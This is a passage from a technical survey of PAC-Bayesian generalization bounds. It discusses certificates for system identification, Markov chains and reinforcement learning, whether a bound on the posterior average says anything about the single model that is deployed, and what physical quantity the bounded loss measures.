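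Ψ ≤ ln E_P[ exp(λR(h)) / (1 + 2λρ(h)/N)^(N/2) ].

R(h) appears on the right-hand side, so to compute the bound, the user needs the true risk of every model under the prior, which is what the bound was supposed to limit. In their example, Eringis and colleagues could calculate R(h) and ρ(h) because they had written the simulated system. It had one unknown parameter and 100 recorded samples, and the bound came to 4.48 at λ = 100. The actual posterior-averaged risk was about 2.03, which anyone who knows R(h) can compute without a bound. A user who doesn't know the plant could assume limits on R(h) and ρ(h), but then the certificate depends on those assumptions.

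The bound also stays loose however long the recording is. As N grows, the right-hand side approaches ln E_P[exp(λ(R(h) − ρ(h)))]. For a model whose errors are uncorrelated over time, all the eigenvalues are equal and R(h) = ρ(h). For other models, the smallest eigenvalue is below the average, so a difference between R(h) and ρ(h) remains however large N is.

Later work fixed this. *PAC-Bayesian bounds for learning LTI-ss systems with input from empirical loss* (2023) covers systems with inputs and gives a much tighter bound, whose penalty shrinks to zero if the noise is bounded. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Learning Partially Observed Stochastic Linear Time-Invariant State-Space Systems* (Petreczky, Al Ahab and Leth, 2026) also allows unbounded noise whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's. Its penalty shrinks like 1/√N for bounded noise, with an extra factor of (ln N)^1.5 for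 squared error with unbounded noise.

The proof by Petreczky and colleagues introduces an imaginary predictor that has been running forever. The real predictor starts from zero at the beginning of the recording, so its early predictions are off, but for a stable model the effect of this start dies out and has a simple bound. The imaginary predictor's errors have the same distribution at every time step, which allows them to use a concentration inequality for *weakly dependent* data, whose dependence fades over time. For unbounded noise, they cut off the extreme values and then bound the effect of doing so.

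### The constants nobody has measured

The bound of Petreczky and colleagues contains two numbers that describe the plant's response to a single shock. The first, a kind of gain, is the total size of the response over all later time steps. The second measures the plant's memory. It is the same sum, but with the response at each step multiplied by the number of steps since the shock.

| Factor a | Gain | Memory |
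| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 9,900 |

A factor of 0.99 is not unusual. For example, a plant has this factor if a disturbance shrinks by half in 0.7 seconds and the engineer records 100 samples per second. Sampling faster gives more data points but also increases both constants.

The engineer can compute the same two numbers for the candidate models, having chosen the set of models. Computing them for the plant would require knowing the system that the recording is supposed to identify. The size of the noise is also unknown, and the bound is very sensitive to it. With unbounded noise, one constant in the bound is at least exp(196s² + 3s), where s is the plant's gain times a standard measure of the noise's spread. At s = 1 this is about 10^86, and no recording could be long enough to compensate. Measuring the output in larger units makes s smaller, but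 it also shrinks the prediction errors that the bound has to limit. So with unbounded noise, the result is more informative about how quickly learning proceeds than about any particular model. The version for bounded noise avoids this exponential, but the engineer has to know the largest value the noise can take.

Petreczky and colleagues also bound the error in the model's parameters, which matters more than prediction error for designing a controller. This bound requires further unknown constants, such as how steeply the true risk rises away from the best parameters.

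### Estimating the dependence from the data

Karagulyan and Alquier (2025) point out in *Empirical PAC-Bayes Bounds for Markov Chains* that earlier bounds for dependent data all contain constants of this sort, and that earlier work assumed limits on them. The bound is invalid if an assumed limit is wrong, and needlessly loose if the limit is too cautious. Karagulyan and Alquier therefore try to estimate the constant from the recording.

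They study Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Their constant is the *pseudo-spectral gap* g, a number between 0 and 1 that is large when the chain quickly forgets its past. For M predictors and a loss between 0 and 1, the main part of their margin is

√( 8 ln(M/δ) / (gn) ).

The product gn therefore acts as an effective sample size. For a chain in which each value is a times the previous one plus Gaussian noise, g is 1 − a². With 20 predictors, 10,000 steps and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.07 if a = 0, 0.16 if a = 0.9 and 0.49 if a = 0.99. Even with no dependence (a = 0), the margin is four times that of the ordinary counting bound.

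If the chain has finitely many states, the user can estimate g by counting how often the chain moves from each state to each other state. Karagulyan and Alquier tested this on simulated chains with 4 to 100 states and up to 10,000 steps, where they knew the true g. For short recordings the estimate was poor, but the bound was vacuous anyway. For longer ones, the bound with the estimated g was almost the same as the bound with the true g, except when g was very small.

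The guarantee is weaker than these plots suggest. The certificate can also fail because the estimate of g is inaccurate. The theorem bounds the probability of this, but the bound depends on the true g and on how rare the rarest state is. In the experiments with 20 states and 10,000 steps, the exponential factor that should make the bound small never falls below 0.98. The simulations are good evidence that the estimate is accurate, but the theorem doesn't give a useful confidence level with 10,000 steps.

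Most physical plants have continuous states, and Karagulyan and Alquier note that estimating g is then impossible without strong assumptions about the chain. They work out one such case, the chain with Gaussian noise above. *Minimax estimation of the pseudo-spectral gap of continuous Markov chains* (2026) extends the approach to continuous chains more generally. But if an engineer records only some of a plant's variables, the measurements usually don't form a Markov chain, because the next measurement also depends on the unrecorded variables.

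### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns a policy by trial and error from numerical rewards. *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026) bounds a policy's *discounted return*, the sum of its rewards with the reward after k steps multiplied by γ^k. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count for less. A hypothesis is one setting of the policy network's weights, and the loss is minus the return. The data are T independent episodes of H steps each, but the steps within an episode depend on one another.

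If V(Q) is the average expected return of policies drawn from Q, and V̂(Q) is its estimate from the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

V(Q) ≥ V̂(Q) − R_max √( τ (1 − γ^(2H)) [KL(Q||P) + ln(√2/δ)] / (T(1 − γ²)) ).

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, and τ is based on the chain's *mixing time*, the number of steps after which the starting state hardly affects where the system is. (The exact definition multiplies the mixing time by a factor of at least four.)

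The proof uses the fact that changing step h of a single episode changes the average return by at most γ^(h−1) R_max/T. An inequality by Paulin for Markov chains turns these limits into a bound on the exponential moment, with τ as the penalty for dependence, and the rest is the usual PAC-Bayes argument. According to Zitouni and colleagues, the amount of data that earlier bounds required grew like 1/(1 − γ)^4, while the amount theirs requires grows like 1/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, the first expression is 100 million and the second is 100.

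The method estimates the returns of other policies by reweighting episodes collected under one policy. The proof assumes that the reweighted rewards stay between 0 and R_max, as ordinary rewards do. This assumption is questionable because changing one step can change the weight of a whole episode.

Zitouni and colleagues built the bound into PB-SAC, a training algorithm based on the widely used Soft Actor-Critic method. Every 20,000 steps, it collects 100 new episodes, adjusts the posterior to improve the bound, and computes a new certificate. They tested it only in simulation, on four walking and running robots. The certified return rose during training and followed the measured return. PB-SAC performed about as well as the original method, and better on a version of one task with rare rewards. A run of a million steps produces 50 certificates, each with δ = 0.1, so about five could be false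 even if every assumption holds.

The user can't look up τ, so PB-SAC estimates it from how quickly the correlation between successive rewards fades, checks this against other signals, and keeps the largest estimate so far. Underestimating τ makes the certificate too tight, while overestimating it only loosens the certificate. The method provides no confidence limit for the estimate, which would not reflect a slow process that has yet to affect the signals, such as a motor gradually heating up.

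The penalty depends heavily on τ. With 100 episodes of 500 steps, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and a KL divergence of 10, it is 2.5 times R_max if τ = 1 and 80 times R_max if τ = 1,000. The highest possible return is about 99 times R_max. Zitouni and colleagues tried fixed values of τ across this range on one of the robots, and report that the certificates stayed meaningful even at 1,000.

### Which certificates can an engineer compute?

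| Work | Data used | What the user must know beyond the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majumdar and colleagues | Independent environments | Nothing about the plant if the runs are real; an accurate simulator otherwise |
| Eringis and colleagues | One recording | The true risk of every model and the covariance of its errors |
| Petreczky and colleagues | One recording | The plant's gain and memory, and the size of the noise |
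| Karagulyan and Alquier | One recording of a Markov chain | Nothing in the formula, but the confidence level depends on the true gap |
| Zitouni and colleagues | Independent episodes | The mixing time, or an estimate that is not too low |

Zitouni and colleagues did not need the mixing time, because their episodes are independent. An engineer can treat each episode as one data point, as Majumdar and colleagues do with environments, and rescale the returns to lie between 0 and 1. With the same numbers as before, McAllester's square-root bound gives a penalty of about 27 times R_max for any τ, provided the reweighted returns stay within their range. The mixing-time bound is tighter only if τ is below about 120, and the engineer would have to be sure of that.

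This approach requires a machine that the engineer can restart many times under comparable conditions, such as a robot arm. A power station may only ever produce one recording. Any limit on its memory then has to come from physical knowledge, such as a known minimum amount of damping, and should appear in the certificate as an assumption. If that assumption is wrong, δ no longer limits the probability that the bound fails.

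## Does a bound on the average say anything about the one model that is deployed?

Control engineers have objected that PAC-Bayes theory typically certifies a distribution over designs, which is a problem for anyone who has to certify a single deterministic design. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025) raise this objection in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control* and propose a rival method that certifies the single design directly. Leblanc and Germain (2025), who work on PAC-Bayes theory, make the same objection in *A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*. Their example is breast cancer diagnosis, where a patient needs one consistent answer and randomly varying predictions would erode trust.

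### How much the average leaves open

Suppose 99% of the posterior weight is on controllers that fail in 1% of runs, and the other 1% is on controllers that always fail. The posterior-averaged risk is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.0199, but no controller in the set has that failure rate. An engineer who installs one controller drawn from the posterior has a 99% chance of getting one that fails about half as often as the average and a 1% chance of getting one that always fails.

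By Markov's inequality, the probability of drawing a hypothesis with R(h) ≥ t is at most R(Q)/t for any threshold t > 0. With R(Q) = 0.0199, the chance of drawing a controller with a risk of 0.1 or more is at most 19.9%. We can't improve this limit from the average alone, because a posterior with 19.9% of its weight on controllers with a risk of 0.1 and the rest on zero-risk ones has the same average. To be 95% sure about the draw, the engineer can claim only that the risk is below 0.398. For 99% certainty, the formula gives 1.99, which is vacuous.

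If the engineer deliberately picks a hypothesis h, its risk R(h) is at most R(Q)/Q(h), so the average is helpful only when the posterior gives h a large weight. In the earlier example with classifiers A, B and C, A had a weight of 0.7 and R(Q) was 0.044, so A's risk is at most 0.063. Under a continuous posterior, every exact parameter setting has probability zero, so the average doesn't limit the risk of any single setting.

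The 99-to-1 example overstates the danger in one respect, because a controller that always fails would also fail on all the training data, and the engineer would notice. Since the bound holds for every posterior at once, the engineer can remove such controllers from the posterior and compute the bound again. Removing 1% of the weight raises a KL divergence of 50 to at most 50.6, which barely loosens the bound. A controller that did well in training by luck is a more serious problem, because the engineer cannot recognise it from the training data.

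### When the average describes something real

The average is a real failure rate if the system draws a new hypothesis at every use. The standard name for this randomised predictor is the *Gibbs classifier*. Oneto, Ridella and Anguita, in *Tuning the Distribution Dependent Prior in the PAC-Bayes Framework*, define it as one that draws a new classifier each time it needs a label. *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) describes the classical theory in the same way.

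If the system draws a new model for each prediction, the 99-to-1 posterior gives a 1.99% probability of failure every time, and no unit is worse than any other. But the system may give different answers to the same input, and reproducing a failure requires a record of which model was drawn.

For a controller, "every use" has to mean every run, because the loss in the robot experiments scored one policy over a whole run. A robot that drew new gains at every time step might reach states that none of the individual policies would reach, and the bound would not cover it.

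The average also describes a fleet in which each robot has its own draw. If a manufacturer draws a separate controller for each of 1,000 robots, about ten robots will be useless. If all the robots make the same number of runs, the fleet will usually fail in 1.4% to 2.6% of its runs, depending on how many controllers are bad. That figure is useful to an insurer who pays for all the damage, but much less useful to someone who buys one robot, because about half of the failures come from the ten or so bad robots.

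Manufacturers normally copy one controller into every unit instead. The fleet then has a 99% chance of failing in 1% of its runs and a 1% chance of failing in all of them. The expected failure rate is still 1.99%, but the effect of a bad controller no longer averages out across the fleet.

### Letting the hypotheses vote

A majority vote weighted by the posterior is deterministic, and its risk is at most 2R(Q). Langford and Shawe-Taylor published this *factor-two bound* in 2002. For each data point, let W be the share of the posterior weight on hypotheses that get it wrong. The average of W over new data points is R(Q). The vote can be wrong only where W is at least one half, and by Markov's inequality the probability of this is at most 2R(Q). In the example, the bound turns 0.0199 into 0.0398. The hypotheses that always fail do no harm here, because with 1% of the weight they can't win a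 vote.

The factor of two is needed because a vote can do worse than its average member, even though people combine classifiers in the hope of doing better. Take three equally weighted classifiers, each wrong on 2% of inputs. The vote is never wrong if no two of them are ever wrong on the same input. But if their errors always come in pairs, two of the three are wrong on 3% of inputs, so the vote's risk is 3%. With more classifiers, the ratio of the vote's risk to the average risk can get as close to two as we like.

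Leblanc and Germain derive an exact relation between the average and any single classifier h:

R(h) = (R(Q) − a) / (b − a).

Here a is the average error rate of the posterior's hypotheses on the inputs that h gets right, and b is their average error rate on the inputs that h gets wrong. The formula requires a and b to differ. In the example with paired errors, a = 0 and b = 2/3, so the formula gives 0.02/(2/3) = 0.03. The factor-two bound is the worst case for a vote, where a = 0 and b = 1/2.

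The engineer cannot compute a and b exactly, because they depend on the unknown data distribution. If the engineer fixed h before seeing the data, further PAC-Bayes bounds can limit both. These bounds are loose when h makes few errors, because only the data points that h gets wrong provide information about b. If the engineer chose h using the data, these bounds no longer apply, so Leblanc and Germain use limits on a and b that hold with certainty. For three equally weighted classifiers, a wrong majority has at least two thirds of the weight, so b is at least 2/3 and the factor drops from 2 to 1.5. In their experiments, this approach consistently gave lower bounds than popular alternatives, by up to a factor of two, though sometimes with lower accuracy.

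Other bounds use the training data to measure how often the hypotheses are wrong together. Let E be the *joint error*, the probability that two hypotheses drawn independently from Q are both wrong on a new data point. Applying Markov's inequality to W² instead of W limits the vote's risk to 4E, which is called the *second-order bound*. The *C-bound* also uses the disagreement D, the probability that the two hypotheses give different labels. With two classes and R(Q) below one half, it limits the vote's risk to

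1 − (1 − 2R(Q))² / (1 − 2D).

Suppose R(Q) is 20%, so the factor-two bound is 40%. If two random hypotheses are both wrong on 5% of data points, D is 30%, the second-order bound is 20% and the C-bound is 10%. If they are both wrong on 15%, D is 10%, the second-order bound rises to 60% and the C-bound to 55%. *On the Disintegration of the Stochastic Majority Vote* (Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule that the C-bound and the second-order bound are at least as good as the factor-two bound when D is at least R(Q), and no better otherwise.

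These comparisons assume that we know R(Q), E and D. To compute a certificate, we have to estimate them from data. E is harder to estimate than R(Q) because it involves pairs of hypotheses drawn from Q, which doubles the KL term in the bound.

Voting also has practical limits. The device must run every voter, and a continuous posterior over neural networks has infinitely many, so an engineer can only approximate the vote with a sample of networks. For a controller, the factor-two argument fails if the policies vote at each time step. Half of them might steer left around an obstacle and half right, and a vote that kept switching sides would drive the robot straight at it, although each policy alone would have passed safely.

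### Deploying the centre of the posterior

Neural-network certificates usually come from a Gaussian posterior, and an obvious candidate for deployment is the network whose parameters are the posterior mean. If the loss is convex in the parameters, Jensen's inequality gives R(mean) ≤ R(Q), so any PAC-Bayes bound on the average risk R(Q) also holds for that network.

When the loss is convex, the average of two settings never has a higher loss than the average of their two losses. For example, if a sensor's correct calibration factor is 1 and the loss is the absolute error, factors of 0.9 and 1.1 each have an error of 0.1, but their mean, 1, has no error. Factors of 1.1 and 1.3 have errors of 0.1 and 0.3, and their mean, 1.2, has an error of 0.2, which equals the average of the two errors.

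The collision risk of steering around an obstacle isn't convex in the steering parameter. Suppose a pillar is directly ahead of a robot. A parameter of −1 takes the robot past on the left, and +1 takes it past on the right. If the posterior gives each setting half the weight, the average collision rate R(Q) is zero. But the mean parameter is 0, which steers the robot into the pillar every time. Because R(Q) is zero, no multiple of it can bound the risk of the mean parameter.

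A Gaussian posterior with a single steering parameter would put a lot of weight near 0, so the collisions would show up in the training error, but with many parameters they may not. If a network has a million weights and the posterior has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each, almost every draw lies at a distance of about 10 from the centre. The average over draws therefore contains little direct information about the centre.

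Linear classifiers are an exception. A Gaussian posterior over their weights is symmetric about its mean, so on every input at least half of the posterior probability is on classifiers that agree with the one at the mean. The classifier at the mean therefore makes the same predictions as the majority vote, and the factor-two bound applies to it.

One approach for neural networks uses *margins*, where the margin on a data point is the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* explains Neyshabur and colleagues' 2018 version of the argument. Suppose the random changes in the weights always move every score by less than γ/4. Then the margins of the drawn network and the central one differ by less than γ/2, so wherever the central network is wrong, the drawn network has a margin below γ/2. A bound on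 the drawn networks therefore gives a bound on the central one, but every training point on which the central network's margin is at most γ must be counted as an error. The noise must also be small enough to satisfy the condition on every possible input, and with Gaussians, halving the noise quadruples the part of the KL divergence that comes from the distance between the prior and posterior means.

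The same reasoning could work for a controller. If an engineer can show that changing the gains within some range never moves the robot's path by 10 centimetres or more, then whenever the central controller hits something, every controller in that range passes within 10 centimetres of it. A PAC-Bayes bound on such near misses, for a posterior restricted to that range, would also limit the collision rate of the central controller. The pillar example would not meet this condition, because the two paths pass on opposite sides of the pillar. The engineer has to use knowledge of the robot's dynamics to limit how far the path can move, because the limit must hold in environments nobody has recorded.

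*Smoothness-Based Derandomization* itself uses neither margins nor convexity. Its starting point is that the engineer can compute the difference between the centre's training error and the average training error. The only extra quantity to limit is the change in this difference between the training data and new data:

[R(mean) − R(Q)] − [r(mean) − r(Q)].

If the training environments contain the pillar, r(mean) is 1 and r(Q) is 0, so the certificate for the mean rightly gives no useful guarantee. The paper bounds the extra quantity for all centres within a chosen distance of the origin, using the slope and curvature of the loss and of the network's outputs. The resulting terms shrink to zero as n grows. The method requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover a loss that jumps from 0 to 1 at a collision.

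### Drawing once and keeping the result

To use a disintegrated bound, the engineer trains the posterior, makes a single draw and ships it. All the randomness is over before the device leaves the factory. The standard form, from Rivasplata and colleagues, is

kl(r(h)||R(h)) ≤ [ ln(Q(h)/P(h)) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / n,

and it holds with probability at least 1 − δ over both the training data and the draw. For continuous parameters, Q(h)/P(h) is the ratio of the two densities at h.

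The bound for a single drawn hypothesis h differs from the Seeger–Maurer bound in two ways. It uses the training error of h itself instead of the average training error over Q, so an unlucky draw that performs badly in training gets a poor guarantee. It also replaces the KL divergence with the logarithm of Q(h)/P(h), whose average over draws from Q is the KL divergence.

In a short proof, Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues multiply exp(n × kl(r(h)||R(h))) by P(h)/Q(h) for each h. When they average the product over draws from Q, Q(h) cancels, leaving at most the average of the exponential under P. That average under P is the quantity X from the proof of the standard bound, and its expected value over samples is at most 2√n. Applying Markov's inequality once to the data and the draw together then gives the result. The proof needs no convexity step, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel.

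The table below gives the certificates for the running case, with n = 10,000, a KL divergence of 50, δ = 0.05 and a training error of 0.05. The first row covers the average over Q, and the others cover one draw from Q.

| Method | Limit on the risk |
| --- | --- |
| Seeger–Maurer bound | 0.077 |
| Disintegrated, density ratio | 0.071 to 0.082 |
| Disintegrated, Rényi divergence | 0.090 |
| Markov's inequality applied to the average kl | 0.22 |
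| Markov's inequality applied to R(Q) | vacuous |

The range for the density-ratio form covers about 95% of draws if the prior and posterior are Gaussians of equal width. The logarithm of the ratio then has a standard deviation of √(2 × KL), which is 10 here. The bounds in the two Markov rows allow a further 5% chance of a bad draw. They are much looser than the disintegrated bounds because they divide by that probability, while the disintegrated bounds depend only on its logarithm.

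Paccagnan and colleagues acknowledge that PAC-Bayes results exist for individual draws, but with additional error terms. These terms are small in the running case. The density-ratio form has no additional term, and about half of draws get a lower limit than the average does.

The Rényi row comes from Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), who replace the density ratio with a divergence between the whole posterior and the whole prior. They use the Rényi divergence of order 2, ln E_P[(Q(h)/P(h))²]. They calculate that, at 5,000 examples, certifying a single draw instead of the average adds only about 0.002 to the limit on the kl when both bounds use this divergence. Most of the rise from 0.077 to 0.090 occurs because this divergence is twice the KL divergence for Gaussians of equal width.

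Viallard and colleagues accept the looser formula because it is easier to minimise. The density ratio changes with every draw, which makes training on it unstable. In one group of their experiments with neural networks, minimising three density-ratio bounds gave limits between 0.25 and 0.30, while minimising the Rényi bound gave 0.011. With a learning rate of one millionth, two of the density-ratio bounds gave about 0.019, so the higher limits seem to come more from the optimisation than from the inequality.

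Disintegrated bounds hold only for the posterior produced by a rule that the engineer fixed in advance, so the engineer can't search freely over posteriors. The rule may include an automatic search over learning rates, provided the search finishes before the engineer draws a network from the posterior. The engineer can draw 20 networks and keep the one with the best certificate only if each certificate uses δ/20. The certificate also doesn't cover the network at the centre of the posterior, even if that network performs better than the randomly drawn one.

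The same correction can protect the buyer of a single robot. A manufacturer who draws 1,000 different controllers can use δ/1,000 for each, which adds 6.9 to the numerator. In the running example, this raises the limit from 0.077 to 0.079 for a robot with a typical density ratio. The certificates of all 1,000 robots are then simultaneously correct with 95% confidence.

### Drawing a whole majority vote

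Bastian and colleagues combine voting with disintegration. In earlier work, Zantedeschi and colleagues (2021) treated the entire vote as random. In their setup, a hypothesis is a list of voting weights, the posterior is a distribution over such lists, and the system draws a new list for every prediction. Bastian and colleagues instead draw one list and use it for every prediction. The certificate then depends on the training error of that vote, so the factor of two disappears.

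On two-class problems, the voters were simple rules that compare one feature with a threshold. The rules and the prior were fixed without using the training labels. The table shows average certificates over ten runs at 95% confidence, with each method trained on its own bound. The *binomial* method bounds the risk of the vote through random votes of 100 rules drawn from the posterior, and its penalty grows with the number of rules drawn.

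| Dataset (examples) | Factor two | Second order | Binomial | Average over drawn votes | One drawn vote | Test error of drawn vote |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edible mushrooms (8,124) | 12.3% | 21.0% | 11.4% | 4.7% | 6.0% | 1.9% |
| Phishing sites (2,456) | 25.7% | 35.6% | 24.6% | 13.6% | 15.3% | 7.9% |
| Credit approval (690) | 43.3% | 69.5% | 54.5% | 28.6% | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| Survival after surgery (306) | 75.7% | 110.6% | 80.4% | 42.2% | 51.5% | 26.8% |
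| Income above $50,000 (32,561) | 46.9% | 53.3% | 41.0% | 24.8% | 26.8% | 24.1% |

Certifying one drawn vote instead of the average raises the certificate by one or two percentage points on the larger datasets and about nine on the smallest. The certificates for one drawn vote are still far below those of the three older methods. The second-order bound is the worst in every row, although it was meant to improve on the factor of two. On a ten-class version of MNIST, with decision trees as voters, it was slightly better than the factor-two bound, at 44.8% against 47.2%.

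A lower certificate didn't always mean a better classifier. On the income data, the drawn votes had a test error of 24.1% in all ten runs, about the same as always giving the more common answer. Votes trained on the binomial bound had a higher certificate, 41.0%, but a test error of only 16.2%. An engineer who chose by certificate would have deployed the worse classifier.

For problems with more than two classes, Bastian and colleagues also train the voters on data. They split the data in half and use each half to train voters that they evaluate on the other half. This produces two votes, and the certificate bounds the average of their risks at 16.0% on MNIST. Because the bound is on the average, an engineer who ships one of the two votes can claim only that its risk is at most twice that, or 32%, unless the engineer also certifies that vote separately.

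### Paying for one hypothesis in full

If the set of hypotheses is finite or countable, no draw is necessary. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the set satisfies

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √( [ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2n ).

McAllester gave this *countable-hypothesis bound* in 1998, and the bounds based on file size are a special case of it. The engineer can pick any hypothesis, for any reason, after seeing the data.

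*PAC-Bayesian aggregation and multi-armed bandits* (Audibert, 2010) compares the bound for a single hypothesis with the PAC-Bayes bound. The KL divergence is the average of ln(1/P(h)) under Q minus the entropy of Q, which measures how widely the posterior spreads its weight. Certifying a single hypothesis instead of an average therefore increases this term by the entropy, on average under Q. Wilson explains the difference in terms of information: if we don't mind which of many good solutions we get, we don't need to count the bits that would single one out.

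Suppose a million controllers perform equally well and each has a prior weight of one in a billion. For any one of them, ln(1/P(h)) is 20.7, while a posterior spread evenly over all million has a KL divergence of 6.9 from the prior. With 1,000 data points and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.109 for a single controller and 0.084 for the average, using McAllester's square-root form. With 10,000 data points, the margins are 0.034 and 0.028. In this example, the margin for the deployed controller is wider by 2.5 percentage points with the smaller sample and by less than one with the larger.

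The entropy of a continuous posterior has no such meaning, and under a continuous prior ln(1/P(h)) is infinite for every exact setting. But a digital controller stores its gains with finite precision, so an engineer can install only finitely many different controllers. Ten 8-bit gains take 80 bits, and if all combinations have equal prior weight, ln(1/P(h)) is 55.5. If the chosen controller completes 1,000 independent training runs without a failure, its failure rate is at most 5.7%, with 95% confidence, by the exact bound for error-free hypotheses. For a neural network with millions of weights, the same approach works only if the network compresses well.

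The simulated robot that steered between cylinders had only 50 candidate policies. With a uniform prior, the penalty for certifying one policy is ln 50 + ln(1/δ), which is 8.5 at 99% confidence. In the Seeger–Maurer bound with 1,000 environments, the term ln(2√n/δ) is already 8.8 before any KL divergence is added. The policy with the fewest training collisions also has a training error no higher than the average under any posterior. The kl version of the countable bound therefore gives that policy a lower certificate than the Seeger–Maurer bound gives any posterior over the 50 policies, so the engineer has no reason to average.

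## Does the bounded number correspond to a quantity an engineer can measure?

The complaint that a PAC-Bayes bound applies to a number without physical meaning goes further than the criticism by Paccagnan and colleagues. Besides the problem of certifying a single design, they object that a tight bound needs a suitable prior, that choosing one often uses up part of the data, and that optimising over distributions takes a lot of computing. Their rival method builds on the theory in *Compression, Generalization and Learning* (Campi and Garatti, 2023), which defines risk as the probability that a hypothesis is inappropriate for a new data point. This is R(h) for a loss of 0 or 1, so both approaches bound the same kind of number for a single hypothesis. Whether an engineer can measure it depends mostly on the loss and on the conditions that produced the data.

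### What the loss counts

If the loss is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, R(h) is a failure probability. Garatti and Campi point out in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that such a probability is also the long-run frequency of failure when the same design meets many independent cases. Their example is a digital filter that processes many signals. R(Q) is also a long-run frequency of failure if the system draws a new hypothesis for each use.

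An engineer can check such a claim. If a certificate limits the failure rate to 2% and a controller then fails in 40 of 1,000 new runs, something is wrong, because the chance of so many failures at a true rate of 2% is below one in 20,000. Haußmann and colleagues point out that new observations can directly test a statement about predictions, while a statement about a model's parameters refers to true values that nobody observes. R(Q) concerns predictions, even though the posterior is a distribution over parameters.

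The frequency is measured in failures per data point. If each data point is a single image and a camera takes ten per second, a limit of 1 in 100,000 allows about one failure every three hours. To limit failures per flight, the engineer has to make each data point a whole flight.

Other losses are harder to interpret. Consider a robot arm that places parts, and let the loss be the position error, clipped at 50 mm and divided by 50 mm. A certified risk of 0.04 then means that the mean clipped error is at most 2 mm. This is a real length, and the engineer can estimate it with a ruler and some patience. But two very different arms satisfy the limit:

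- Arm A misses by 2 mm every time.
- Arm B is exact in 96% of its moves and misses by 50 mm or more in the other 4%.

If the parts tolerate errors below 20 mm, arm A never fails. By Markov's inequality, the certificate implies that at most 2/20, or 10%, of moves have errors of 20 mm or more, and no better limit follows from the mean alone. The certificate also doesn't limit the mean unclipped error. If each of arm B's misses is a metre, its mean error is 40 mm.

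An engineer can bound the rate of errors of 20 mm or more directly by using a loss that counts them. In the running case, with 10,000 training moves, a KL divergence of 50 and δ = 0.05, a mean clipped training error of 1.04 mm gives the 2 mm certificate. If 0.5% of the training moves miss by 20 mm or more, the Seeger–Maurer bound for the counting loss limits such misses to 1.7%, instead of the 10% implied by the 2 mm certificate. Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti (2023), in *The Pick-to-Learn Algorithm*, define the risk of a regression model as the probability that its error exceeds a level the user chooses, and a PAC-Bayes user can do the same. The engineer could also certify five thresholds at once by giving each a fifth of δ, and the limit at 20 mm would still be about 1.7%.

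The same conversion works for the surrogate loss used in neural-network training, which can be as low as 0.06 when the network makes an error. A certified surrogate risk of 0.04 therefore guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 66%.

Control engineers often prefer a quadratic cost, which adds the squared error to the squared control effort, with a weight that the designer picks. The cost could be, for example, the squared error in mm² plus a tenth of the squared motor voltage. A mean cost of 25 could then come from 5 mm errors with hardly any voltage, or from no error and about 16 volts. Since neither term can be negative, an upper limit of 25 on the mean cost means that the root-mean-square error is at most 5 mm. The engineer can therefore get a limit on a physical quantity, but it will be loose if most of the cost comes from the motor voltage.

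### Losses without a ceiling

The arm's clipping point was chosen for mathematical convenience. Alquier states the basic bounds for a loss between 0 and C, and the margin is proportional to C. In the running case, Catoni's linear form gives a margin of 2.6 mm for errors clipped at 50 mm. If the engineer doesn't clip the errors but knows they can never exceed 500 mm, the margin is 26 mm.

A quadratic cost usually has no upper bound. *PAC-Bayesian Certificates for Quadratic Closed-Loop Control* (2026) handles such costs with a function that bounds the loss's *cumulant generating function*, the logarithm of its exponential moment. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) extends the theory to losses under several tail assumptions, which describe how rare very large losses are.

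How much does such an assumption need to include? For a loss that cannot be negative, a limit M on the mean squared loss of every hypothesis is enough. The proof of Catoni's linear form then works with the inequality exp(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2 in place of Hoeffding's lemma, and at the best λ the margin is

√( 2M [KL(Q||P) + ln(1/δ)] / n ).

If the arm's root-mean-square error is at most 10 mm for every controller under the prior, M is 100 mm² and the margin is 1.0 mm. The result limits the actual mean error, in millimetres and without clipping.

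But M is a property of the unknown distribution, and the training data can't confirm it. A one-metre error once in every 10,000 moves adds only 0.1 mm to the mean error, but it accounts for the full 100 mm² that M allows. A training set of 10,000 moves has a 37% chance of containing no such error. The engineer therefore needs a physical reason for the limit, such as a mechanical stop or a monitor that halts the arm. Clipping avoids the assumption, but the resulting bound doesn't show how large the large errors are.

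### Worst cases and subgroups

Arms A and B have the same mean clipped error, but B's worst errors are much larger. The *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst fraction α of cases, shows this difference. For α = 5%, the CVaR is 2 mm for arm A and 40 mm for arm B, because 4% of B's moves have a clipped error of 50 mm and the other 1% in its worst 5% have no error.

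*PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* restates a PAC-Bayes bound on CVaR that Mhammedi and colleagues proved in 2020. The bound limits the average CVaR of hypotheses drawn from Q, with CVaR computed separately for each hypothesis. This is stricter than limiting the CVaR of the averaged loss, because averaging the losses first lets one hypothesis's low losses offset another's high ones.

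In most terms of the dedicated CVaR bound, αn replaces n, because only the worst cases provide information about the tail. With 10,000 moves and α = 5%, the effective sample is 500. If the average over the worst 5% of the training moves is 10 mm, the bound is 60 mm, which is vacuous because the error is clipped at 50 mm. A cruder argument gives a tighter limit here. The mean of the worst 5% can't exceed the overall mean divided by 0.05, so the 2 mm certificate already limits CVaR to 40 mm. With 100,000 moves and the same training figures, the dedicated bound gives 19 mm and the cruder argument gives 26 mm.

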